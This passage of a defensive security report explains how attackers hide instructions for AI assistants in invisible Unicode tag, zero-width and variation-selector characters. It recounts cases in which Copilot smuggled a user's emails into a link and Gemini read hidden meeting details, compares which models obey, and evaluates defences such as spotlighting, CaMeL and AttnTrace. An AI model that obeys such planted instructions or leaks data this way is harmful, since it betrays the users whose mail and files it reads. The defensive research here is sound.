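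Nobody is likely to reread an old support ticket, or one message among 20,000 in a mailbox, before an assistant retrieves it, so hiding the payload there only gives a detector another clue. An attacker can leave the payload in plain view, as in EchoLeak, and a tool that compares the displayed page with the extracted text would find no difference.

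## Invisible Unicode characters

Some Unicode characters have no visible form. Unlike white text, which becomes readable once an extractor discards its colour, instructions written in these characters stay invisible when someone copies the text, converts it to plain text or removes its styling.

### Characters that display as nothing

Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, called a code point. Besides letters and symbols, it includes characters that only affect the text around them. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 of these control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and found 130 that had no visible effect in any of them. Other programs may display some of the 130.

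Attackers can most easily use the characters in the tag block. According to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, these were originally invisible markers for the language of a text. Unicode has since deprecated that use, but some emoji still need the characters. The Scottish flag emoji, for example, is a black flag followed by tag characters that spell a code for Scotland.

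The tag block has a counterpart for each ordinary keyboard character, so anyone can write a whole English sentence in tag characters. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* lists some of their official names, such as "TAG LATIN CAPITAL LETTER L". Under the Unicode rule quoted in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, software that doesn't support tags doesn't display them and leaves the neighbouring text unchanged. Hiding text this way is called ASCII smuggling, after the older standard that defined the keyboard characters.

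Zero-width characters take up no space on the line. Two of them, the joiner and the non-joiner, control whether neighbouring letters connect. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* shows that an attacker can encode any text with just two invisible characters, using one as 0 and the other as 1.

A variation selector is a Unicode character that sets the form of the character before it, such as the black-and-white or colour version of an emoji. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) counts 256 selectors and notes that they change nothing on screen after an ordinary letter. A byte also has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte and a row of them can encode any data.

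### Why some models read them

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens for a model, has whole tokens for common words, but many tokenizers split a rare character into the bytes that encode it. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, a tag letter takes four bytes. The first three are the same for every tag letter, and the last identifies the letter. OffSecML Wiki describes the result, roughly correctly, as an alternating sequence of a tag marker and the original character.

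A model that has learned this pattern can read tag characters without an explanation, much as a person can learn to read a simple substitution cipher. Rehberger infers that the models saw these characters in their training data.

Codes built from zero-width characters or variation selectors are harder for a model to decode, because the attacker has to invent the code. *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026), from FireTail, which sells monitoring for AI systems, describes a test with instructions encoded in variation selectors after an emoji. Gemini detected the unusual characters but couldn't decode them until the researchers explained the code, and then it followed the instructions. The method also worked on Grok at the second attempt, but not on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Meta's assistant. An attacker who has to explain the code in visible text loses much of the benefit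 of hiding the instruction.

Some services delete invisible characters before they reach the model. A model that does receive them may fail to interpret them, or may interpret the instruction but not follow it. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026), in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, tried to determine which of these had happened when a model didn't react. They built a tool that lets teachers hide an instruction in an assignment, so that a chatbot adds a telltale phrase if a student pastes the assignment in. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B received the hidden text but never followed it, while the larger Qwen3-235B followed it in all 12 trials.

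They also report that the tokenizers of Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 4 Scout didn't preserve the characters. That seems doubtful for Llama 3, whose tokenizer can represent any character as bytes. The model may have received the characters but never learned what they meant.

### Copilot hides stolen data in a link

Cisco's *Understanding and Mitigating Unicode Tag Prompt Injection* dates the first public demonstration to 11 January 2024, when the researcher Riley Goodside showed that harmless-looking text pasted into ChatGPT could contain an invisible instruction that made the chatbot generate an image.

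Six days later, Rehberger reported to Microsoft that Copilot was also vulnerable to ASCII smuggling. Microsoft closed the report the next day as low severity. He then built a full attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes:

1. The attacker puts instructions in an email or a shared document, and the user asks Copilot about it.
2. Copilot follows the instructions and searches for another of the user's emails, without asking for approval.
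3. Copilot converts that email's contents into tag characters and adds them to the address of a link in its answer.
4. The user clicks the link, which sends the contents to the attacker's server.

Here the invisible characters mainly hid the stolen data. The attacker's instructions could be in ordinary text, and Rehberger's included an example to help Copilot produce the tag characters. He used the attack to steal sales figures and Slack login codes.

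The user had to click the link, so the attack wasn't zero-click. But the link looked short and ordinary in the answer, whereas in the Slack AI attack the stolen key was readable in the link's address. Rehberger notes that a user who hovered over the link might still notice something wrong.

He reported the full attack on 10 February 2024, and by 2 July it no longer worked for him. Copilot had apparently stopped displaying such links, but Microsoft didn't answer his question about how it had fixed the flaw. The attack is therefore evidence only about Copilot in early 2024.

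### Gemini and a meeting with two titles

In 2025 the FireTail researcher Viktor Markopoulos tested six assistants with tag characters. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters. In one test, the visible text was a request for five random words, but Gemini followed the hidden instruction and printed "FireTail".

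The researchers also sent a calendar invitation with hidden text in its title. According to vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, the victim saw "Meeting." while Gemini read out "Meeting. It is optional." Hidden text could also make Gemini give a false organiser, description or meeting link. The victim didn't have to accept the invitation. vict0ni says Gemini processes the event as soon as it arrives, but the example shows only what happens when Gemini reads an event to the user.

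FireTail reported the problem to Google on 18 September 2025, and Google replied that it would take no action. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google considered it social engineering, meaning the deception of a person, and not a security bug. (The article's own example of ASCII smuggling is a prompt in tiny type, which is actually hidden by styling.)

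Google is right that a false meeting link does harm only if the user trusts it, but users who open the invitation to check what Gemini told them will see nothing that explains it. An attacker could also hide a command instead of a false statement, and some commands need no further decision from the user.

Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* credits OpenAI with fixing the behaviour that Goodside found. In Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, Rehberger writes that OpenAI seems to be the only vendor to have dealt with it in the model or its API, which would also protect other companies' products that use the model.

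### Which models still obey

In summer 2026, Google's and xAI's models still obeyed instructions written in tag characters. Aiersilan and colleagues tested three models through their APIs on 5 August, running six trials on each, and tested two others through their chat products.

| Company | FireTail's result in 2025 | Result from Aiersilan and colleagues in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini vulnerable | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash obeyed in every trial |
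| xAI | Grok vulnerable | Grok 4.5 obeyed in every trial |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT appeared to remove the characters | GPT-5.6 Sol did not react, probably because the service removed them |
| Anthropic | Claude appeared to remove the characters | Claude Opus 5 read the text, did not obey and warned the user |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek vulnerable | V3 and V3.1 obeyed in fewer than half of trials |
| Microsoft | Copilot appeared to remove the characters | Not tested |

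The evidence on earlier Claude models conflicts. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* says that Anthropic's models are known to interpret tag characters, and Aiersilan and colleagues give Claude 3 to 4 their highest rating for obedience. They based that rating, like their ratings for other older models and DeepSeek, partly on other people's reports. FireTail's result may reflect a filter in the chat product that the model itself lacked.

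In some trials, Aiersilan and colleagues added a visible request that contradicted the hidden instruction by asking for an answer with no reminders or extra lines. Grok 4.5 followed the hidden text in five of six trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six, while the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash always followed the visible request. All three usually ignored the hidden text when the user told them to disregard any instructions in the pasted material.

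Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, found that models obeyed hidden text much less often when they received no help. He gave five models 30 trivia questions with a different answer hidden in each, encoded in either tag characters or a binary code of zero-width characters. Without tools or hints about the encoding, the models gave the hidden answer alone in at most 1.1% of cases. With a tool for running Python code but no hints, they did so in 0 to 11% of cases.

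The models gave the hidden answer much more often when they had both the tool and an explanation. Claude Opus 4 then gave it every time with tag characters, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 70% of the time with zero-width characters. GPT-5.2 almost never gave it with tag characters, even when the prompt explained them. Graves suggests a difference between tokenizers, but an OpenAI filter that removes tag characters and not zero-width characters would explain the result at least as well.

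The explanations in these tests were in the system prompt, which an email sender doesn't control. Graves therefore treats the high rates as a measure of what models can decode, not of how often they would follow a hidden instruction in a document.

Graves's low rates may differ from the Gemini and Grok results partly because he tested no models from Google or xAI. His hidden text also contradicted the visible question, while the teachers' instruction usually just added something to the answer. In both studies the hidden text was in the user's own message. An email or shared file normally reaches a model as tool output, which is meant to carry less authority than a user's message, so models may obey hidden text there less often.

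### Mail, documents and indexes

Aiersilan and colleagues sent 256 bytes of hidden text through common office software and checked whether it came out unchanged. It did in Gmail and Outlook, so a stranger can use tag characters in an ordinary email. A mail filter that searches for suspicious phrases won't find one written in tag characters unless it decodes them first. Zero-width characters, which Barracuda reported in the October 2026 campaign, can also break up a visible word so that a filter doesn't recognise it.

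Word, Google Docs, Slack, Notion and PDF text export also preserved the hidden text. Posts on X and some versions of Apple Notes lost it. A shared document can therefore keep its payload as it passes through several programs. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates the same problem with a skill, a file of instructions that an agent loads for a particular task. Rehberger added instructions that a person reviewing the file wouldn't see.

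Software can detect tag characters more easily than white text because it only has to check each code point, without working out colours or rendering the page. Giving the model an image of the page removes them completely, because they are invisible in the image.

Software that indexes a knowledge base often normalises text, which means converting different forms of a character into one standard form. trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out that NFKC, a common kind of normalisation, leaves tag characters in place, so the software has to delete them explicitly.

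Invisible characters can also affect whether a search finds the passage. If the embedding model can't decode them, they may act as noise and move the passage's embedding away from those of the questions it was meant to match. Aim's tests for EchoLeak showed how far small changes in characters can move an embedding. The attacker can compensate by adding visible text on the subject of those questions.

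Hidden text also takes up a lot of space. In Graves's binary code, a 12-character instruction became 96 invisible characters. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* found that most variation selectors take four tokens each in several models. At one selector per character, a hidden 100-character instruction would need about 400 tokens. A knowledge base with 300-token chunks would split it, and a search might return only one piece.

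### What stripping costs

Deleting the whole tag block takes about one line of code and does little damage to ordinary text. The other invisible characters have more uses. Graves warns that removing every zero-width character would break some Indic scripts and emoji, and recommends targeting the patterns that attackers use. This table applies that advice to each group:

| Characters | What deleting all of them would damage | A narrower rule |
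|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | The flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which would become plain black flags | Keep them only in a valid flag sequence |
| Zero-width joiner and non-joiner | Spelling in Persian and some Indic scripts, and emoji made of several parts, such as families | Keep them only between characters that use them |
| Variation selectors | The colour style of some emoji, and variant forms of Chinese characters in some names | Keep one only after a character that has such variants |

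A rule that only limited consecutive invisible characters would be easy to avoid, because an attacker could put one after each visible letter. A company that handles only English text could delete more of these characters, but it would still occasionally damage a customer's name or message.

Some programs store each tag character as two halves, and an attacker can interleave the halves of several characters so that deleting one creates another. The software may therefore have to repeat the deletion, according to trackr.live. The filter also has to run before a person approves the text, or that person may approve something different from what the model receives.

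Rehberger's Windsurf post says that many applications remove tag characters from both the model's input and its output. Filtering the output would have stopped Copilot from hiding an email inside a link, but Copilot could still have put the email there in ordinary letters, and a user in a hurry might click the link anyway.

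## Defences at each point along the route

A defence can keep a stranger's text out of the assistant's searches, flag or mark the text as it enters the context, make the model less likely to follow it, or block the harm if the model does. A single defence that never failed would be enough, but most only make an attack less likely to succeed at one stage, and some cover only one or two of the three routes.

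| Stage | Defence | Routes it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before selection | Leaving outside mail and unaccepted shares out of searches | Email and forced sharing | The assistant misses useful outside material |
| Before selection | Review before indexing | Knowledge base | Staff time and slower updates |
| Before selection | Provenance labels | All three | Every program that copies the text has to keep the label |
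| On entry to the context | Injection classifiers | All three, if they scan fetched text | False alarms |
| On entry to the context | Marking untrusted text | All three | Small for simple marks; weak models misread encoded text |
| In the model | Training to ignore instructions in data | All three | Only someone who can retrain the model can do it |
| After the model | Blocking images and unknown links | All three | Fewer pictures and working links in answers |
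| After the model | Confirmation before sending or sharing | All three | Interruptions |
| Planning and action | Barring untrusted text from choosing actions | All three | Trouble with tasks that depend on what a text asks for |

### Before the search

EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot hadn't searched mail from outside the company. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts. They accept that this makes Copilot less useful, since it may ignore something relevant. An engineer who asks mostly about internal designs would lose little, but a buyer or recruiter, whose work depends on outside mail, would lose much more.

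The equivalent defence against forced sharing is to search a shared file only after the user accepts it, which is less disruptive than ignoring outside mail. A company can also keep support tickets and reviews in a separate index that only the support team's assistant searches.

The case for limiting what the assistant can search rests on how search works, not on trial results. A search can't return text outside its scope, however well the attacker has written it. But the limits don't cover a message from a colleague's hijacked account, or a stranger's paragraph that an employee has pasted into a report. They also don't help when the user asks the assistant to read an outside message.

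A company needs to check each page or ticket before adding it to a knowledge base's index. Software can delete invisible characters and compare the displayed page with the extracted text, and a reviewer can then look for instructions to a model as well as for spam and errors. The company has to index the reviewed copy, because the author may change the original later. This takes little work for a handbook that changes a few times a week. A help desk with hundreds of tickets a day would probably have to rely on software alone or leave the tickets out. There is little evidence on how well such reviews work, since few researchers have studied ways to protect the stored collection.

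Provenance labels allow finer rules if software attaches them to every chunk when a message or file arrives. A rule could then let the assistant summarise a stranger's email but not search the user's files while that email is in its context. Reddy and Gujral recommend provenance-based access control for assistants like Copilot, though they didn't test it.

The label showing who wrote a piece of text has to stay with it when someone copies it. In the ConfusedPilot example, Bob pasted Eve's false figures into his own report, where they would carry his label instead of hers. Software also has to save the results of the sender checks when the mail arrives, because the agent may not be able to look them up later.

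Reddy and Gujral also suggest labelling outside text in the prompt by wrapping it in tags and telling the model to give it no authority. They describe this as a hard separation, but it works only if the model respects the tags. A label gives firmer protection when ordinary software reads it and decides whether to allow the next search or message.

### As the text enters the context

An injection classifier estimates whether a text contains instructions aimed at a model. It has to scan the fetched emails, files and passages, because a filter on the user's own messages misses the planted text.

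When a classifier flags malicious content, the product needs a rule for handling the rest of the material. Google says that if one of several emails is malicious, Gemini may not summarise any of them. Withholding the summaries is safer than giving a false one, but a stranger might be able to disable the feature for a while by sending a deliberately suspicious email.

Ahmed and colleagues tested three layers of defence around a RAG chatbot. The first screens the user's question with a classifier and a list of known attack patterns. The second uses provenance to rank retrieved text below the operator's instructions. The third checks the answer against policy rules and looks for signs that its meaning has drifted. On 5,080 harmless and hostile samples, the three layers together cut the average attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3%. The rate was about 39% with the best single layer and about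 35% with a published guardrail system.

The layers added a median delay of 61 milliseconds, which few users would notice. They also gave a false alarm on 4.8% of harmless samples, which could matter much more. If that rate held for email and one message in 10,000 was an attack, the system would raise about 480 false alarms for every attack, and people would soon stop reading the alarms.

The 11.3% figure is not a good estimate for a current product, because the test used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B and mixed direct attacks by users with indirect ones. The classifier screened only the user's input, so only the other two layers could defend against a poisoned ticket.

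Attackers who know how a filter works have beaten many published filters by rewriting their text to get past them. A further difficulty is that a model can accidentally follow an honest instruction meant for a human reader, as Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*.

Their own defence, spotlighting, leaves the text in the context but marks it as untrusted. They tested three versions:

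- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a special character.
- Encoding converts the whole text into a standard code, such as base64, that a capable model can read.

In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey instructions in the marked text.

The Microsoft team measured spotlighting on OpenAI models from 2023, so its results don't describe current models. It used 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, between 50% and 60% of the attacks succeeded. A plain warning in the system prompt barely helped, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0%. When the model answered questions about the documents, 8.0% of attacks succeeded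 with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. The paper's headline claim of a fall from over 50% to below 2% therefore fits encoding better than datamarking.

Datamarking did not reduce performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, but GPT-4 still performed well on most tests, so Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models.

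The attacks in this test were variations on one simple demand, and none tried to get around the marking. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who learned the system prompt could insert matching delimiters. The LLMail-Inject contest was a harder test of spotlighting because entrants knew how each defence worked.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google researchers applied spotlighting by inserting a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. They found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection, whereas Hines and colleagues had explained it as a continuous reminder of where the text came from. The Google team also expected the method to fail in some languages. If they are right, spotlighting may do little against wording that stays effective when the marker splits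 it.

Developers can also repeat the user's task after each piece of fetched text, so that an injected instruction is never the last one the model reads. This method, called prompt sandwiching, requires no training, but each repetition lengthens the context. *RAISED* (2026) uses it as a baseline.

### Training the model to ignore the text

Developers can also train a model on conversations in which fetched text contains instructions, and reward it for continuing the user's task. *RAISED* does this through self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. This training covers all three routes because the model learns the same behaviour whether the text comes from an email, a file or a search.

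The best recent figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. The test was an indirect prompt injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results:

| Model | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
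| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. If each attempt on Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The measured 2.0% is a little lower, which suggests that some tasks resist every attempt while a few are easier to attack.

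The environment an assistant works in can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model used extended thinking and operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

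By July the figures for web browsing looked much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. That is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

The number of attempts doesn't show whether the attacker adapted. Fifteen prepared texts are an easier test than 15 tries by someone who studies each failure and rewrites the message. Neither the Gray Swan rates nor the Opus 4.6 rates show which kind of attacker the models faced. Anthropic has separately reported that an adaptive attacker combining several known techniques had a 1% success rate. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, that figure still represents meaningful risk.

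Applying any of these rates to a mailbox requires a fresh test. The MemGhost emails usually succeeded against an agent running in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Meta SecAlign's good benchmark results didn't carry over to the LLMail-Inject emails.

Training a model to ignore instructions also doesn't teach it which statements are true. In Li's tests, current models repeated a hidden false claim every time they received it. An attacker's email that gives a new bank account for a supplier may succeed without containing any instruction.

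### Blocking the harm after the model has followed the text

If the model follows a planted instruction, ordinary software can still block the resulting action. These controls cover all three routes because they don't depend on where the instruction came from.

When answers appear on a screen, the main control is to stop the page from loading images from addresses the model has written. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Superhuman all did this partially, using lists of permitted domains, and each time researchers got data out through a permitted domain. Blocking all outside images would prevent this, but users would lose charts and pictures from the web. A compromise is to load only images whose complete addresses were already in a trusted source, because an address the model has assembled can carry data.

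Links are harder to block because people want to use them, and blocking every link in an answer would make a research assistant nearly useless. The software can instead remove links to unknown sites, or show the full address and ask the user before opening it. Neither measure helps much if the address belongs to a service that anyone can use to collect data.

The equivalent control for agents is to require the user's confirmation before an agent sends mail, shares a file, changes a calendar or runs code. The warning in Manus came too late because it appeared after the code had run. The program, not the model, should display the real recipient and the exact content, because a model under an attacker's control could describe a theft as a routine reply.

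Asking the user to confirm actions works best when it is rare, because a person who approves 40 harmless messages a day will probably approve the next one without reading it. An agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask, so it has to wait until morning or do only what the user approved in advance.

The evidence for output controls comes mostly from individual flaws and their fixes, not from measured success rates. Those cases show that missing one channel can defeat the whole control. The calendar attack that Miggo disclosed in 2026, for example, needed no link or image. A company therefore has to list every place where an assistant can write something that an outsider can read, including support tickets and shared calendars.

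### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

A system can stop untrusted text from influencing which actions the assistant takes. In 2023, Willison proposed one way to do this, the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns this idea into a working system. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the meeting date in an email and add it to the calendar. Following the account in *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL would handle the request like this:

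1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: get the email, extract the date, create the event.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a date.
4. The interpreter stores the date with a label that records where it came from and what the system may do with it.
5. Before it creates the event, the interpreter checks the label against a security policy.

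If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only return the wrong date because it can't add a step to the program.

CaMeL adds labels and policies to Willison's pattern because a wrong value can still be dangerous, for example when the program uses it as an email address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that an attacker might change a recipient's address or a file name, but the interpreter would then block the unauthorised flow of data. It also reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and injections, with comparable performance on the tasks.

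The loss of usefulness depends on what people ask for. The privileged model can plan "find the date and add it to my calendar" in advance, but not "do what Anna asks in her email", because the steps depend on what the email says, and showing the model the email would remove the protection. The user would have to read the email and make a more specific request. Somebody also has to write policies that are strict enough to prevent data leaks without making the assistant constantly stop to ask for permission.

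CaMeL also can't correct false information in an email. If the user asks for a summary, the attacker's text can still distort it, as with the false security warning in Gemini's summaries. Similarly, a passage planted in a knowledge base can still cause an answer to give the wrong refund period.

*CaMeLoT* extends the approach with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before it runs. A company could use such a rule to require approval before an agent that has read private files sends any message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL for systems in which several agents work together, like the one that ran the attacker's script in Chang and colleagues' Enron test. Microsoft's FIDES tracks the flow of information through an agent and applies fixed rules to it.

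### A mailbox that has to accept outside mail

In an invented example, a buyer at a furniture company asks an assistant, "When will the timber arrive? Draft a reply to thank the supplier." The assistant can search mail and company files and send messages.

An attacker has taken over the supplier's email account and sends a message about the delivery. The message asks the reader to look up the prices competing suppliers have offered and include them in the reply. It uses no hidden text and never mentions AI.

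The company can't exclude this supplier from the search, because the buyer needs the delivery date. The message comes from the right address and passes the sender checks, so it gets the label "known supplier". It reads like an ordinary business request, so the classifier lets it through. Spotlighting and training make the model less likely to follow the instructions in the message, but it may still follow them.

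The defence that still works is a limit on what this request can do. The buyer asked for a date and a thank-you note, so the plan is to search the mail, extract the date and draft the note. It doesn't include a search of company files, and the supplier's message can't add one. Even if an earlier task had left the rival prices in the context, a policy could keep data labelled "internal" out of messages to outside addresses.

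| What the attacker tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Make the assistant search for rival prices | The fixed plan has no file search |
| Put the prices in an image address | The page doesn't load images from addresses the model has written |
| Put the prices in the reply | The policy blocks internal data from mail to outsiders |
| Give a false delivery date | The false date reaches the buyer |

Confirmation would give less protection here than it seems to, because the reply goes to the supplier's usual address and the buyer would have to notice the prices in the text. No control in the table catches the false date. The buyer could check the date against the order record or phone the supplier on a number already on file.

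These limits also stop the assistant from using rival offers to negotiate with this supplier, which the buyer may sometimes want. To allow this, the company would need an exception that lets the buyer approve particular figures for a particular message.

### Lower risk or a guarantee

Developers who layer their defences argue that several imperfect ones together can make attacks rare enough to accept. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who says that the attacks' success rate "drops to ~0" when the company combines a well-trained model, probes that look for injections and Auto Mode in its coding tool, Claude Code. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft similarly combines hardened system prompts, spotlighting and the Prompt Shields classifier.

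This approach works with open-ended requests and doesn't require someone to foresee every step. The drop from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 shows that training can still reduce the risk.

The opposing view is that a low rate gives no guarantee against someone who keeps trying. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* argues that neither prompt-based defences nor training provides formal guarantees, and that both are vulnerable to adaptive attacks. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded at least part of this point in December when it said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

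If an attack works on 0.2% of assistants and an attacker reaches 10,000 of them, about 20 attacks succeed. If the software has a rule that blocks sending internal data to outsiders, and the rule has no gaps, none of those 20 attacks can steal data that way.

A guarantee covers only the actions and data that the policy describes, and EchoLeak showed how an attacker can use a permitted service to get around a rule that looks complete. But engineers can find and close a gap in a rule as they would any other software fault, which is much easier than showing that a model will resist every sentence an attacker could write.

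The limits therefore seem the better choice for actions that would do serious harm, such as sending confidential files or changing payment details. Layers are more reasonable where the worst result is a poor summary that somebody will check. They are also the only defence available when a task is too open-ended for a fixed plan. Microsoft has built both kinds of defence, since it sells Prompt Shields, which is a layer, and also developed FIDES, which imposes limits.

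### Tracing a bad answer to its passage

After a successful attack, the company has to find and remove the passage that caused it. The citations in the model's answer are an unreliable way to find that passage, as EchoLeak and the Slack AI attack showed.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses attention weights, which are numbers inside a model that show how strongly each word of the answer drew on each word of the context. Averaging these weights over a whole passage works badly, because most words carry little information and attention can be split among several planted passages. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five highest-scoring tokens in each passage. It repeats the calculation on 30 random samples, each containing 40% of the passages, so that fewer planted passages split the attention at a time.

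The researchers compared AttnTrace with TracLLM, an earlier method that removes parts of the context and measures how the answer's probability changes. In the main test, they planted five PoisonedRAG passages per question, retrieved 50 passages and had each method flag five passages as suspicious.

| Collection | AttnTrace: planted passages found | Time | TracLLM: planted passages found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
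| Natural Questions | 96% | 8.5 seconds | 89% | 144 seconds |
| HotpotQA | 95% | 8.1 seconds | 80% | 135 seconds |
| MS MARCO | 89% | 5.8 seconds | 79% | 96 seconds |

For instructions planted in much longer texts, AttnTrace found 78 to 85% of the affected segments and took 19 to 44 seconds on powerful data-centre GPUs, so it is better suited to investigations than to checking every answer.

Companies can't see the attention weights of closed models such as GPT-5, but they can use a smaller open model to trace the answers. Wang and colleagues did this by running AttnTrace on Llama 3.1 8B. Planted instructions controlled 60% of GPT-5's answers before the researchers removed the five passages that AttnTrace flagged, and none afterwards. But AttnTrace always flags a fixed number of passages. If it flags five and the attacker planted three, at least two of the five weren't planted, so someone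 should check them all before deleting any.

Tracing can also help a classifier that struggles with long contexts. DataSentinel flagged every clean context in one of these tests. When it examined only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, it flagged 6% of them, but missed up to 21% of successful attacks.

An otherwise useful page may contain a false sentence. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes RAGCharacter, a system that tries to find the exact words that caused a bad answer. It saves the question, the retrieved passages and the answer each time the assistant runs. When someone reports a bad answer, it blanks out one passage at a time and asks the model again. It then does the same with sentences and phrases inside the passage that most affected the answer, and finally narrows down the suspect phrase by repeatedly halving it.

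Cui and Liu scored the overlap between the words RAGCharacter marked and the words the attacker had planted, with 1 for a perfect match. Across five attacks, average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. In the worst case, on MS MARCO, 23% of the characters it marked were not part of the attacker's text.

Each test requires another call to the model. RAGCharacter caps each round at five passages, five sentences, 12 phrases and six halvings, and runs at most three rounds. A shortcut that first searches the retrieved text for words from the bad answer often needs only one extra call. The company also has to store what its assistant read, which may include private mail.

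All five attacks in the study planted false answers, so the bad answer usually appeared in the planted text. In an attack like EchoLeak, the answer contains a secret from an internal document, so the shortcut of searching for matching words could lead to that document instead of the attacker's email. Blanking out whole passages might still find the email, but Cui and Liu didn't test this kind of attack. They also replayed the original set of passages, so their results don't show whether the repair lasts after the company rebuilds its index and searches again.
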